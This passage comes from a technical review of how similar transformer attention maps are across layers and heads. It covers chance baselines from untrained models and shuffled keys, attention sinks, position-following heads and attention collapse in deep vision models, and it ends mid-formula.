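These measurements were used to divide each head's layers into runs of consecutive layers. A layer joins a run if its similarity to every layer already in it is at least 0.5. The model can then store one set of keys for distant tokens per run, which reduces its cache of keys and values by about 35%. Each layer still keeps its own values, and keys make up only half of the cache, so at least 70% of the keys for distant tokens must come from another layer, which means that runs must average more than three layers.

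However, a threshold of 0.5 is lenient. Ma and colleagues say their score runs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (identical), but their formula is the plain Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical rows. They probably mean one minus the divergence in base 2. If so, two layers that score 0.5 share at most half of their attention weight.

This leniency may resolve an apparent conflict over head matching. Mu and colleagues found that matching heads by position works no better than pairing them randomly, yet Ma and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both grouped layers successfully by position. The randomly paired heads in Llama 3 8B had a mean divergence of about 0.2, which is about 0.7 on Ma and colleagues' probable scale and well above their threshold. Xiao and colleagues subtracted the divergence from ln 2 and got their best results for self-attention with a threshold between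 0.3 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 allows an average divergence of up to 0.29, and 0.3 allows up to 0.39, so typical random pairs from Llama 3 8B would pass there too. Neither grouping therefore requires heads with the same number to be more alike than random pairs.

In many recent models, several heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, forming a key-value group. *VSPrefill* found that, on long inputs, maps were highly consistent among heads in the same group but differed significantly in structure between groups and between layers. Some agreement within a group is expected because its heads compare their queries with the same keys. The divergence between layers is harder to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' results, but both findings can be true. Distant layers may differ in structure while neighbours remain similar, and two maps with visibly different patterns can still pass a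 threshold that requires only half of the weight to overlap.

*Kascade* (2025) found that nearby layers of Llama 3.1 8B also often select similar sets of tokens at these lengths, which is a looser kind of agreement.

### What averaging over heads can hide

The lowest divergences for Llama and Gemma come from averaging the attention maps of each layer's heads before comparing layers, which can make two layers look alike even if they share no map.

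Comparisons of whole layers can hide large differences between the heads inside them. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3 1.7B, a language model with 28 layers. In most layers, at least one pair of heads had outputs with a cosine similarity near zero. The results of comparing whole layers' outputs varied smoothly with depth and didn't reflect these differences. A head's output depends on its value-output part as well as its attention map, so these measurements don't directly show how different the maps were.

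Another reason to expect averaged maps to agree is that different language models rank the tokens in a document similarly by how much attention they receive. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) calculated the attention each token receives from a whole model by averaging over all heads and all attending tokens, weighting each head's attention by the size of what it writes to the residual stream. Across 67 language models and 850 documents, they compared each model's ranking of the tokens with the consensus of the other models, after removing the average effect of position. The rank correlation was 0.87, and it fell to 0.02 when they used the consensus for a different document.

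These models come from different laboratories and differ in training data, size and architecture. If their attention still falls on similar tokens overall, the text must largely determine where it falls. Two layers of one model also process the same text, so their head-averaged maps could be similar even if no head in one layer repeats a head in the other. Maiorca and colleagues average over far more heads and rows than a comparison of two layers does, so their 0.87 can't be used to estimate how much the shared text contributes to similarity between layers.

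Full maps can also be very similar between separate models. *IAM* (2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.954 between attention maps in different-sized models of the Qwen2 series. The average between models from different series was only 0.568, but these models split text into different tokens, and aligning the tokens may have lowered the score. The 0.954 figure is a useful reference point for cosine similarities between layers, because two models can reach it without sharing weights or a residual stream.

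The similarity of attention maps also depends on the design of the attention mechanism. The Differential Transformer computes each head's map by subtracting one softmax map from another. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) compared the heads of all layers with each other and found larger cosine distances between maps than in a standard Transformer, which it interprets as less redundancy. Using fewer, wider heads in a standard model did not have the same effect. Part of the difference may come from the subtraction, which can cancel weight that many heads place on the same tokens, such as an attention sink. That shared weight strongly affects cosine similarity, so removing it would make the heads look more distinct even if their attention to the remaining tokens changed little.

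## How similar would the maps be by chance?

By the calculation below, two untrained heads of the size found in BERT should have a total variation similarity of about 0.83, even though their weights are unrelated. Their attention maps are both nearly uniform, so they overlap heavily. This similarity is higher than any in the trained 24-layer BERT, where best-matched heads scored from below 0.5 to about 0.8. We therefore can't conclude from a raw score alone that training made two heads alike.

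Bhojanapalli and colleagues, by contrast, write that random models do not produce similar attention maps, and infer that the similarity comes from the structure of the problem domain. Their evidence is a theorem about attention logits and an experiment on a model trained on random data, but neither measures the maps of a model with random weights.

### The theorem about logits

The theorem, Lemma 1 in their paper, concerns two heads that read the same residual streams. Fix the streams, and draw every entry of the two heads' query and key matrices independently from a distribution with a mean of zero. Let a be the score that the first head computes for some pair of tokens before softmax, and b the score that the second head computes for the same pair. The lemma states that

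E[(a − b)²] = 2E[a²] = 2E[b²]

where E is the average over all draws of the weights. The paper leaves out the division by √d_k, which would multiply every term by the same constant.

To prove it, expand the square:

E[(a − b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

The streams are fixed and the two heads' weights are independent, so E[ab] = E[a]E[b]. Each score is a sum of terms that contain one query weight times one key weight. These weights are independent with mean zero, so every term has mean zero, and E[a] = E[b] = 0. Therefore E[ab] = 0, so the cross term disappears and the two logits are uncorrelated. Both heads draw their weights from the same distribution, so E[a²] = E[b²], which gives the result.

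Assuming that both heads receive the same streams makes the result stronger, because neighbouring layers of a real model receive slightly different ones. However, the lemma requires the heads' weights to be independent, so it does not cover models that share query-key weights between layers.

Lemma 1 compares the difference between the logits with their size, and the ratio is 2 whatever that size is. Softmax, however, is very sensitive to size. For example, the logit rows (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) have a summed squared difference exactly twice the summed square of either row, as in the lemma. After softmax they become (0.276, 0.226, 0.249, 0.249) and (0.249, 0.249, 0.276, 0.226), with a total variation similarity of 0.95. If we multiply all the logits by 50, the ratio is still 2 but the similarity drops to 0.01. The lemma is compatible with either value, so we can't infer from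 it alone how similar the maps of random heads are.

### From unrelated logits to overlapping maps

To get from logits to maps, we need to know how widely the logits in a row are spread. Assume that a row has n keys and that each head's logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Write the first head's logits as s·z, with z a standard normal variable. When n is large, the sum of exponentials in the softmax is close to n·exp(s²/2), so n times the weight on a token is about

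U = exp(sz − s²/2)

For the second head, call the same quantity V and its normal variable z′. The similarity of the two rows is the sum of the smaller weight at each token, which for many keys approaches the average of min(U, V). By symmetry, this is twice the contribution to the average of U from the cases where U is the smaller of the two. Weighting a standard normal variable by exp(sz − s²/2) simply shifts its mean from 0 to s. The expected similarity is therefore

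S₀ = 2 P(z + s < z′) = 2 P(z′ − z > s) = erfc(s/2)

where P is a probability and erfc, the complementary error function, is a standard function for the area in the tails of a bell curve.

For small s, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about one eighth of the average of (U − V)², which comes to s²/4 with natural logarithms.

The value of s for an untrained head depends on the width of the model and the starting weights. Suppose that layer normalisation has given the entries of each stream a variance of 1, and that the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) uses this common setting for its small causal models. In a BERT that is 768 numbers wide, each entry of a query or key is a sum of 768 products, so its variance is 768 × 0.02² = 0.307. The dot product of a query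 and a key is a sum of 64 products of these entries, so its variance is 64 × 0.307². Dividing the dot product by √64 leaves a standard deviation of 0.307. The head size cancels, so s is the width of the model times 0.0004.

| s | Expected total variation similarity | Width of an untrained model with this s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 250 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 750 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 7,500 |

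At s = 0.307, the similarity is 0.83 and the divergence is about 0.024. Mu and colleagues call two distributions highly similar when their divergence is below 0.05, and this is less than half of that. The 24-layer BERT has a width of 1,024, which gives s = 0.41 and a similarity of 0.77.

Wider models start with sharper maps if their weights are also initialized at 0.02. At a width of 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, s would be 1.64 and the similarity would be only 0.25. By the conversion used for the trained models, the mean divergence would be at least 0.32, well above the roughly 0.2 that Mu and colleagues found between randomly paired heads after training. Near-uniform maps could therefore explain BERT-like scores in a small untrained model, but may not explain them in a large one.

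### Where the calculation could be wrong

The formula is accurate only when there are enough keys for the sum in the softmax to be close to its expected value. Getting the typical error in that sum down to 10% takes ten keys at s = 0.31, about 170 at s = 1, and about 800,000 at s = 3, so the last row of the table is a limit that few real inputs reach. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) handles this regime with the random energy model from physics, which, like untrained attention, divides exponentials of random numbers by their sum.

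The assumption that logits are independent across tokens is more doubtful. If the streams of any two tokens have a cosine similarity of ρ, their logits share a component, which cancels in the softmax. The remainder has a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). For the 768-wide BERT, a ρ of 0.5 raises the expected similarity from 0.83 to 0.88, and a ρ of 0.9 raises it to 0.95. At a width of 4,096, a ρ of 0.9 would raise it from 0.25 to 0.71.

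Untrained models make their tokens more alike. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, passed sequences of random vectors through 12 untrained self-attention blocks and compared the vectors within each sequence after every block. Their cosine similarity rose steadily towards 1 with depth, and faster for sequences of 16 tokens than for sequences of 512. This happens because a head with a nearly uniform map adds roughly the same mixture to every token's stream. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* likewise predicts that when queries and keys vary too little, attention's outputs for all input tokens point in a single direction. So untrained maps probably become flatter, and more similar to each other, in deeper layers.

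The calculation also compares two heads picked without looking at their maps, whereas published scores usually involve some selection or averaging. Matching each head with the most similar of 12 would raise the expected similarity by only about 0.02 for a single row of 512 keys, and by less over a whole map, because nearly uniform maps are all about equally similar. Averaging the 12 heads of each layer before comparing layers has a larger effect, because it shrinks the random variation by a factor of √12 and raises the expected similarity to 0.95.

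Finally, the calculation has no causal mask, which would make the early rows more alike.

### What researchers have seen in untrained models

Several works describe how flat untrained maps are, but they do not compare maps between layers. Li and colleagues assume uniform attention in part of their theory, arguing that query-key products at initialisation centre on zero and vary very little. The calculation above suggests this approximation is fair for their smaller models (768 wide) but rougher for their 1.2-billion-parameter model. At that model's width of 2,048, s would be 0.82 and two heads would overlap by only 56% if their tokens were unrelated.

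*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) shows a vision model's attention maps before and after training and describes the untrained model as attending "completely uniformly over all tokens". This description is based on looking at the maps, and weights that vary by 30% around their average would probably look uniform next to a trained map. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) measured the entropy of the total attention that each token receives. Attention concentrated on particular tokens in trained Llama and Mistral models, but not in a randomly initialised model with 468 million parameters, even though that model's hidden states had become very similar.

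The flat stage is short. *$S^3$* (2026) ran the same ten 1,024-token passages through saved training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1.4B. Attention entropy fell only during roughly the first 2% of training steps.

*Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) directly compared attention maps from trained and untrained models. It gave protein sequences to BERT, PLUS (which learned from proteins), and a randomly initialised model. Within each layer, it paired the heads of two models one to one to minimise the summed absolute difference between their maps. In almost all layers, BERT's maps were closer to the random model's than to those of PLUS, both before and after fine-tuning.

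BERT may still have learned something about which tokens to attend to, because a flat map is never very far from any other map. The rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) have a similarity of 0.4 with each other, but each has a similarity of 0.55 with the uniform row. Two trained heads that focus on different tokens will therefore both be more similar to an untrained head, whose map is nearly flat, than to each other.

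Wu and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialised models using CKA on the hidden representations, not on the attention maps. Their charts of attention similarity did not include random models, so the comparison does not provide a baseline for attention. Layers within a random model had highly similar representations, and random models of one family were more alike than random models of different families. The bottom layers of trained models also resembled many layers of random ones, perhaps because a random model merely passes information from bottom to top.

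By Lemma 1, two heads with independent weights have uncorrelated logits even if their inputs are identical, so highly similar residual streams in an untrained model do not by themselves make its attention maps similar. The maps still overlap heavily if the logits are small, but they would overlap just as much if the two heads were given different texts of the same length.

Random weights do not remove all structure, either. Zuo and colleagues studied causal models without positional encodings, which normally tell a model where each token is. They measured how often a token's vector is more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. In untrained six-layer models, this share was 0.47 to 0.49 for the token embeddings, about chance level, and 0.97 to 0.99 after the first layer. Training lowered the share after the first layer to between 0.80 and 0.95. Under a causal mask, the tenth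 and eleventh tokens average over almost the same set of tokens, so their vectors are similar. The pattern disappeared when Zuo and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the weights from 0.02 to 0.2. That change multiplies s by 100, so each token would attend to one or two others instead of averaging over all of them.

### A model trained on random data

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared two six-layer BERT models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on random data. They ran both models on 10,000 Wikipedia examples and 10,000 random examples, and charted the similarity of the most similar pair of heads for every pair of layers. The model trained on Wikipedia had more similar maps on both kinds of input. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of test data, so they concluded that the redundancy results from training on natural language.

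The result does show that the architecture and training procedure alone don't produce the full similarity. It doesn't show how similar the maps of an untrained model are. A model trained to fill in blanks in random data can't do better than guess by overall frequency, because the context contains no information about the missing tokens. Training therefore doesn't favor any particular map, but it may still change the weights and so the sharpness of the maps. Without knowing how sharp each model's maps were, we can't tell whether the Wikipedia model's maps were more similar because its heads attended more to the same tokens or only because the maps were flatter.

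The charts show only the most similar pair, so a few heads that share a simple pattern, such as attending to the previous token, could also account for much of the difference. That pattern does not help a model trained on random data.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeated the measurement for a six-layer BERT with 1 million examples and got essentially the same chart as with 10,000, so sampling noise is not a concern.

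### Five baselines and what they test

Each of the comparisons proposed so far keeps some features of the original model and removes others:

| Baseline | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture, input text | Would the score be this high without training? |
| Random training data | Architecture, training procedure | Does the similarity depend on learning from real text? |
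| Shuffled keys | Sharpness of each row | Do the heads favour the same tokens, or are they just equally flat? |
| Different sentences | Trained model, token positions | How much of the agreement comes from position alone? |
| Random head pairs | Trained model, input text | Is a head closer to its match than to other heads? |

The shuffled-key baseline needs no new model and no simulation. For two rows p and q with n entries, the average similarity over all random reorderings is

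S₀ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ min(pᵢ, qⱼ)

For the rows compared earlier for "loudly", p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the 16 minimums add up to 2.4, so the baseline is 2.4/4 = 0.60. The rows' actual similarity of 0.80 is higher, but much of it comes from there being only four tokens. In a causal map, the reordering must include only the tokens that the mask permits. Otherwise, the masked zeros would lower the baseline and make the heads look more alike than they are.

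This test counts a shared attention sink as real agreement, since shuffling moves the sink's weight to a random token. The different-sentence baseline counts it as chance agreement. Mu and colleagues took two sentences with equal numbers of tokens and compared every pair of layers in Llama 3 8B, using one layer's attention on the first sentence and the other's on the second. Any agreement must then come from position, such as a preference for the first token or for recent ones, unless the sentences share wording, as prompts from one benchmark can when they follow a template. They show the results in a chart but give no overall figure to subtract from their main results.

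Random head pairs are the most demanding comparison, because the heads share a model, a text and a set of positions. Mu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, pairing each head with its best match instead of a random head removes at least half of the divergence in most layers. Some of that reduction would occur even if all 32 candidate heads were unrelated to the one being matched, because the lowest of 32 divergences is below their average. A fair baseline would also choose the best match among 32 shuffled maps.

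### Correcting a score for chance

Given a baseline S₀, the usual correction is

S′ = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

S′ is 0 when a pair is only as similar as the baseline and 1 when the pair is identical. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two human raters, has the same form. For the two rows above, S′ = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the heads' similarity is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

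The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the scores for the trained 24-layer BERT are corrected for chance using the calculated random-weight value of 0.77, the highest head's score falls from 0.8 to about 0.1 and the fifth-lowest head's from 0.6 to about −0.7. Taken literally, this would mean that most of BERT's heads are less similar to their counterparts than two untrained heads are to each other. That is probably true but not very informative, because training sharpens the maps, and sharp maps can differ more.

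Shuffled keys are the better baseline for judging whether trained heads look at the same tokens. If BERT's rows were as sharp as those produced by normal logits with s = 1, the baseline would be 0.48, and correcting for chance would reduce a score of 0.6 to 0.23. With s = 3, the baseline would be 0.03 and the corrected score would be 0.59. Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not report how sharp the maps are, so we can't tell from the published scores which case is closer. They do cite *What Does BERT Look At?*, which found that heads in BERT's first layers attend broadly while later ones attend to specific tokens. An uncorrected score of 0.6 would then be weaker evidence that heads look at the same tokens in the early layers than in the late ones.

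For the same reason, the correction should come before any averaging. Suppose one pair of flat heads has S = 0.9 and S₀ = 0.9, and one pair of sharp heads has S = 0.5 and S₀ = 0.1. Their corrected scores are 0 and 0.44, with a mean of 0.22. Averaging first gives S = 0.7 and S₀ = 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.4, nearly twice as high.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a more careful version for comparing hidden representations between models. They shuffle the order of the inputs for one of the two models, so that its representation of one image, say, lines up with the other model's representation of an unrelated caption. They recompute the similarity after each shuffle, usually 200 times. Instead of the average of these scores they subtract a high threshold τ, which unrelated models exceed at most 5% of the time:

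S′ = (S − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if S is below τ

A positive corrected score counts as a significant result. If the reported figure is the highest score over many pairs of layers, the correction also uses the highest score from each shuffle, because correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum still leaves the result too high. In a test on artificial models made of random noise, the highest CKA score rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. An upper bound on this inflation grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that bound, the highest of 144 pairs of heads can exceed the average by about 1.4 times as much as the highest of 12.

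The correction changed a well-known result, that language and vision models grow more alike as the language models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues checked this on 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. A different measure, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, had a correlation of about 0.85 both before and after correction.

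CKA's chance level rises with the ratio of columns to rows in the tables compared, but this source of inflation hardly affects attention maps. Hidden representations can have thousands of columns, while the attention tables that Wu and colleagues compared have only one column per head and many rows.

A more serious difficulty for attention is that the guarantees from Gröger and colleagues require exchangeable samples. The researchers warn that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the grouping. The cells of an attention map are grouped, since each row sums to one and the rows of one text depend on each other. Shuffling word pairs freely across rows and sentences would disrupt both the row sums and the dependence between rows. Shuffling keys within a row preserves the row sums but still treats the rows as unrelated.

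*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examines cases where the chance level differs between pairs of layers. With the nearest-neighbour measure, the chance level is the same for every pair: k/(m − 1) when each of m inputs has k neighbours. With standard CKA, it is higher for layers whose representations spread over more dimensions. The threshold for the maximum similarity across pairs should then lie near the highest chance level of any pair, and the correction can reverse the ranking of two pairs of models. A version of CKA without this bias has a chance level of zero for every pair and avoids the reversal.

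Total variation similarity has the same weakness as standard CKA, because its chance level depends on how flat the two maps are. If a model's flattest heads had a shuffled-key baseline of 0.9, a threshold for the best pair in the whole model would be about 0.9 or higher. A pair of sharp heads with a similarity of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.1 would fail the test, even though it is much stronger evidence of agreement than a flat pair with a similarity of 0.9. Correcting each head against its own baseline, and repeating the best-match step within the shuffled maps, avoids this problem.

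### Untrained models as controls in other interpretability work

Missing baselines have caused similar trouble in other interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods detected responses to social scenes in a dead fish. To reproduce the effect, the paper ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal vectors to predict better than chance whether a review was positive, because positive and negative reviews use different words and a random network preserves some of that difference.

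*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into features that people can try to interpret. Automated ratings of how interpretable the features are were surprisingly similar for random and fully trained models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing any finding on randomised versions of the same network. It suggests re-randomising all the weights, re-randomising a single block, or using a partly trained checkpoint. Each option tests a different hypothesis. Several take no more compute than one run of the model, and 20 random draws are enough for significance at the 5% level.

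Both suggestions would work for attention maps. Re-randomising one layer's query and key weights would show how similar its maps are to the previous layer's when both layers receive nearly the same residual stream from the trained model, but the second layer's query and key weights are untrained. If Pythia is typical, maps from a checkpoint just after the first 2% of training would already be about as sharp as the final model's, so a change in average sharpness could not explain any later rise in similarity.

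A control can also match the scale of the trained weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) looks for heads whose value-output part maps words to related words, such as countries to capitals. It also ran the same test on random matrices with the same mean and standard deviation as the trained matrices in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, no random matrix passed. If training has enlarged the query and key weights, random query and key matrices drawn this way would produce larger logits than an untrained model does. The chance level would then be lower than 0.83 and more realistic.

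## What makes the maps of trained models agree?

In language models, much of the agreement between layers comes from attention weight that goes to the first token or to tokens at a fixed distance, regardless of the text. Some agreement remains when researchers remove the first token, and its cause is less clear. In very deep vision models, the maps of later layers flatten out and become alike in much the same way as the maps of untrained models.

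### Agreement that does not depend on the text

Suppose a head in layer 7 gives the first three tokens of one text the weights (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and the first three tokens of another text the weights (0.8, 0.05, 0.15). A head in layer 8 swaps these two sets of weights between the texts. On either text, the two heads have a total variation similarity of 0.90.

Averaged over the two texts, both heads have the row (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the fixed parts of their maps are identical. The parts that change with the text are exactly opposite, because whenever one head gives more weight to the second token, the other gives less. If the layer 8 head had matched the layer 7 head on both texts, the similarity would have been 1, so only the last 0.1 of the score depends on whether the heads respond to the text in the same way.

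A researcher can distinguish the two kinds of agreement by averaging each head's map over many texts, then comparing the averages and the deviations from them separately. A fixed map can still be useful, since a head that always attends to the previous token copies different information depending on what that token is.

### A slowly changing residual stream

Mu and colleagues attribute the similarity of neighbouring layers to the similarity of their inputs, since each layer only adds to the residual stream.

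For two heads' maps to agree, training must also have given the heads query-key parts that respond to the same features, because heads with independent weights have uncorrelated logits even on identical inputs. Two heads can have the same map with completely different queries and keys, so the near-zero cosine similarity that Mu and colleagues found between the queries and keys of neighbouring layers does not rule out a response to the same features. For example, multiplying both W_Q and W_K by −1 reverses every query and key, which gives each a cosine similarity of −1 with the original, but it leaves every dot product and therefore the map unchanged.

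In vision models, similar streams and similar maps occur together. In *DeepViT*, Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained a Vision Transformer with 32 blocks (layers) and compared each block's output with the final one. The attention maps had become similar from about block 17, and the outputs almost stopped changing after block 20. Zhou and colleagues attribute the stalled outputs to the similar maps, but the correlation fits equally well if similar outputs cause similar maps. A more direct test would use layer 8's query and key weights to compute a map from the stream that layer 7 received. If that map hardly differed from layer 8's usual one, the difference between the two layers' maps would have to come from their weights.

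### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each row of weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to some token. A head with nothing to retrieve can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes these attention sinks as approximate "no-ops" that leave the residual stream almost unchanged.

The residual stream also explains how a sink can affect many layers at once. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews research that traced sinks to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a token's stream. Once an early layer writes these values, they stay in the stream, where the heads of all later layers can read them. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the beginning-of-sequence token from position 1 to position 16, and it still became a sink. In Llama 2 7B, its massive activations appeared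 in layer 2 and the sink in layer 3. A sink can also be an ordinary first word or letter, such as "Once", "The" or "Q" in the prompts that Mu and colleagues list.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three language models of about a billion parameters and classified 52–81% of their heads as first-token heads. The sinks formed first in the middle layers and spread outward. In OLMoE 1B-7B, they appeared in layers 7–10 and 12–13 after about 0.4% of training, but layer 2 had none until almost halfway through. In another model, the lowest four layers never acquired any. This probably helps explain why early layers are so often the exception to the general similarity.

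A shared sink guarantees some overlap between two maps, but it cannot explain the similarity in every model. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* found almost no first-token sink in Pythia-1B on artificial sequences of repeated tokens.

Sinks depend partly on the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found that the sink's strength in Pythia 410M varied between prompts, mainly in the middle and last layers. If sinks in several layers strengthen on the same prompts, that part of the layers' agreement carries some information about the input.

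### What remains without the first token

When Mu and colleagues removed the first token from Llama 3 8B's attention rows, the divergence between neighbouring layers stayed near 0.05. The sink is therefore not the only cause of the similarity, at least for the last token's row in prompts of about 40 tokens. The test does not show which heads produce the remaining agreement or whether that agreement depends on the text.

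The first uncertainty comes from averaging over heads. Mu and colleagues do not specify whether they rescaled each head's row before averaging or rescaled the average. Suppose 24 of a layer's 32 heads give 95% of their weight to the first token and the other 8 give it 20%. If they rescaled the average, those 8 heads supply 84% of the weight on the remaining tokens, so the result mostly describes them. If they rescaled each row first, all heads count equally, but the comparison uses only 5% of the original weight from each of the 24 heads, scaled up 20 times.

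The most-attended tokens in one physics question suggest that part of the remaining agreement reflects the format of the text. In layers 25 and 26, around 60% of the attention weight outside the first token goes to line breaks, punctuation and the letter "A" that introduces the answer. Two layers could agree on these tokens for almost any question in the same format. Some of these tokens may also be sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. Certain feed-forward networks create them by pushing a token's vector towards the direction of the main sink. Removing the first token leaves these secondary sinks in place.

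Mu and colleagues describe the attention weights as significantly different in their baseline, which uses two unrelated sentences, so position and the main sink cannot account for all the similarity found within one sentence. But the contrast must be limited in the later layers, because if two layers each give the first token at least 70% of their weight, the divergence between them cannot exceed 0.21, whichever sentences are used.

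### Heads that follow position

Some heads attend mainly to tokens at a fixed distance. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such heads in Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Qwen2.5 they found heads that attend to the current token, to the token one or two places back, and to tokens more than 500 places back. The patterns persisted on randomly generated prompts.

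They trace these patterns to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. In the heads that they studied, the queries before rotation are nearly the same for every token, and so are the keys. The rotation then produces almost all the variation in the logits. For a token at position i attending to one at position j, the logit is

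logit(i, j) = Σₗ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

where the θₗ are the fixed rotation frequencies, and the amplitudes Aₗ and phases φₗ hardly depend on the tokens. A head attends to a particular distance when the cosines peak together there. As an example, take frequencies of 2, 1 and 0.5 radians per token, amplitudes of 2, and phases that make all three cosines peak one token back. The logit is 6 for the previous token, but only 2 for the current token and for the one two places back. Among the five nearest tokens, counting the current one, the previous token gets 96% of the weight.

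Two positional heads that attend to tokens at the same relative distance will have nearly identical maps on any text. Positional heads therefore make the maps of different layers more similar, but only when heads in those layers attend to the same distance.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how well models perform with fixed attention maps. They averaged each head's map over a collection of texts, used this average for every input, and then trained a small classifier on the frozen model's internal vectors. Across six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and six language tasks, replacing all the maps lowered performance by 8% on average. Replacing the maps in only the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on the input caused little or no loss.

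About 90% of the average maps in the smaller version of RoBERTa had a diagonal pattern, with each token attending mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the special markers at the start and end of a sentence. Because so few patterns are common, some heads in different layers will have similar maps whatever the text.

The fixed patterns are not all interchangeable, though. Hassid and colleagues also gave every head in the same model one simple pattern, in which weight decreases with distance, or set all the weights to zero:

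| Maps used in all heads | Judging grammar | Judging sentiment | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Each head's own average | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| One pattern that decreases with distance | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| All zeros | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The heads' own averages did much better than the shared pattern, which suggests that the heads differ usefully even in the fixed part of their maps. The grammar score fell by about a third, which shows that the changing part matters too.

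These results do not measure how much of the similarity between layers is fixed. Hassid and colleagues did not compare the average maps of different layers, and their classifier could use every layer to compensate for what the fixed maps lost. They also found that models with better original scores lost more performance with fixed maps, so fixed patterns may be a poorer substitute in today's much stronger models.

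### Flat maps in deep vision models

As in untrained models, flat maps make the tokens more alike, which flattens the next layer's maps. In Zhou and colleagues' 32-block Vision Transformer, the maps covered neighbouring patches in the early blocks, widened with depth and ended up nearly uniform, a pattern they call attention collapse.

They measured this by taking the cosine similarity between heads with the same number in different blocks, separately for each token. A comparison counted as similar if it reached the average similarity among nearby blocks. More than 90% of comparisons after block 17 met this threshold, which doesn't mean that the maps had a similarity of 0.9. By their count, 5 of 16 blocks had similar maps in a 16-block model, 11 of 24 in a 24-block model and 16 of 32 in the deepest. Image classification accuracy stopped improving after 24 blocks.

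Zhou and colleagues also report a similarity below 30% between different heads within the same block. This is hard to reconcile with nearly uniform maps, which would make those heads alike too. Head numbers are also arbitrary, so a head has no reason to match the head with the same number in the next block better than the other heads there. The discrepancy may come from the relative threshold.

Their remedy, re-attention, mixes the maps of a block's heads before applying them to the values:

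output = Norm(Θᵀ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)) V

Θ is a learned table with one weight for each pair of heads, and Norm is a normalisation step. The paper compares this method with two simpler changes to the 32-block model. One divides the logits by an extra number, the temperature, to make the maps sharper, and the other randomly sets some attention weights to zero.

| Change to the 32-block model | Blocks with similar maps | Accuracy |
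|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 79.3% |
| Temperature that falls with depth | 13 | 79.0% |
| Learned temperature | 10 | 79.5% |
| Random zeros in the maps | 8 | 79.5% |
| Re-attention | 0 | 80.9% |

Setting random entries of the attention maps to zero halved the number of blocks with similar maps but improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. Zhou and colleagues explain that the zeros make the maps differ without adding anything to the outputs, which stayed nearly as similar as before. Making maps less alike is therefore not enough to improve a model much. Re-attention also changes what each head can compute, so its larger gain may not come from the lower similarity.

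In *MaiT*, Li, Ardestani and Hassoun (2022) measured the attention maps of a 36-layer version of DeiT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.75 across the last eight layers. Restricting one head in every layer to attend mainly to neighbouring patches left the average at 0.75. Restricting all three heads in the early layers and one head in the rest lowered it to 0.65. Both restricted models have one restricted head per layer in the last eight layers, so the difference there must come from the early layers, which affect both the later layers' inputs and their training.

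Flat maps can reach a cosine similarity of 0.75 without having anything in common. For two unrelated rows with many entries, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + c²)

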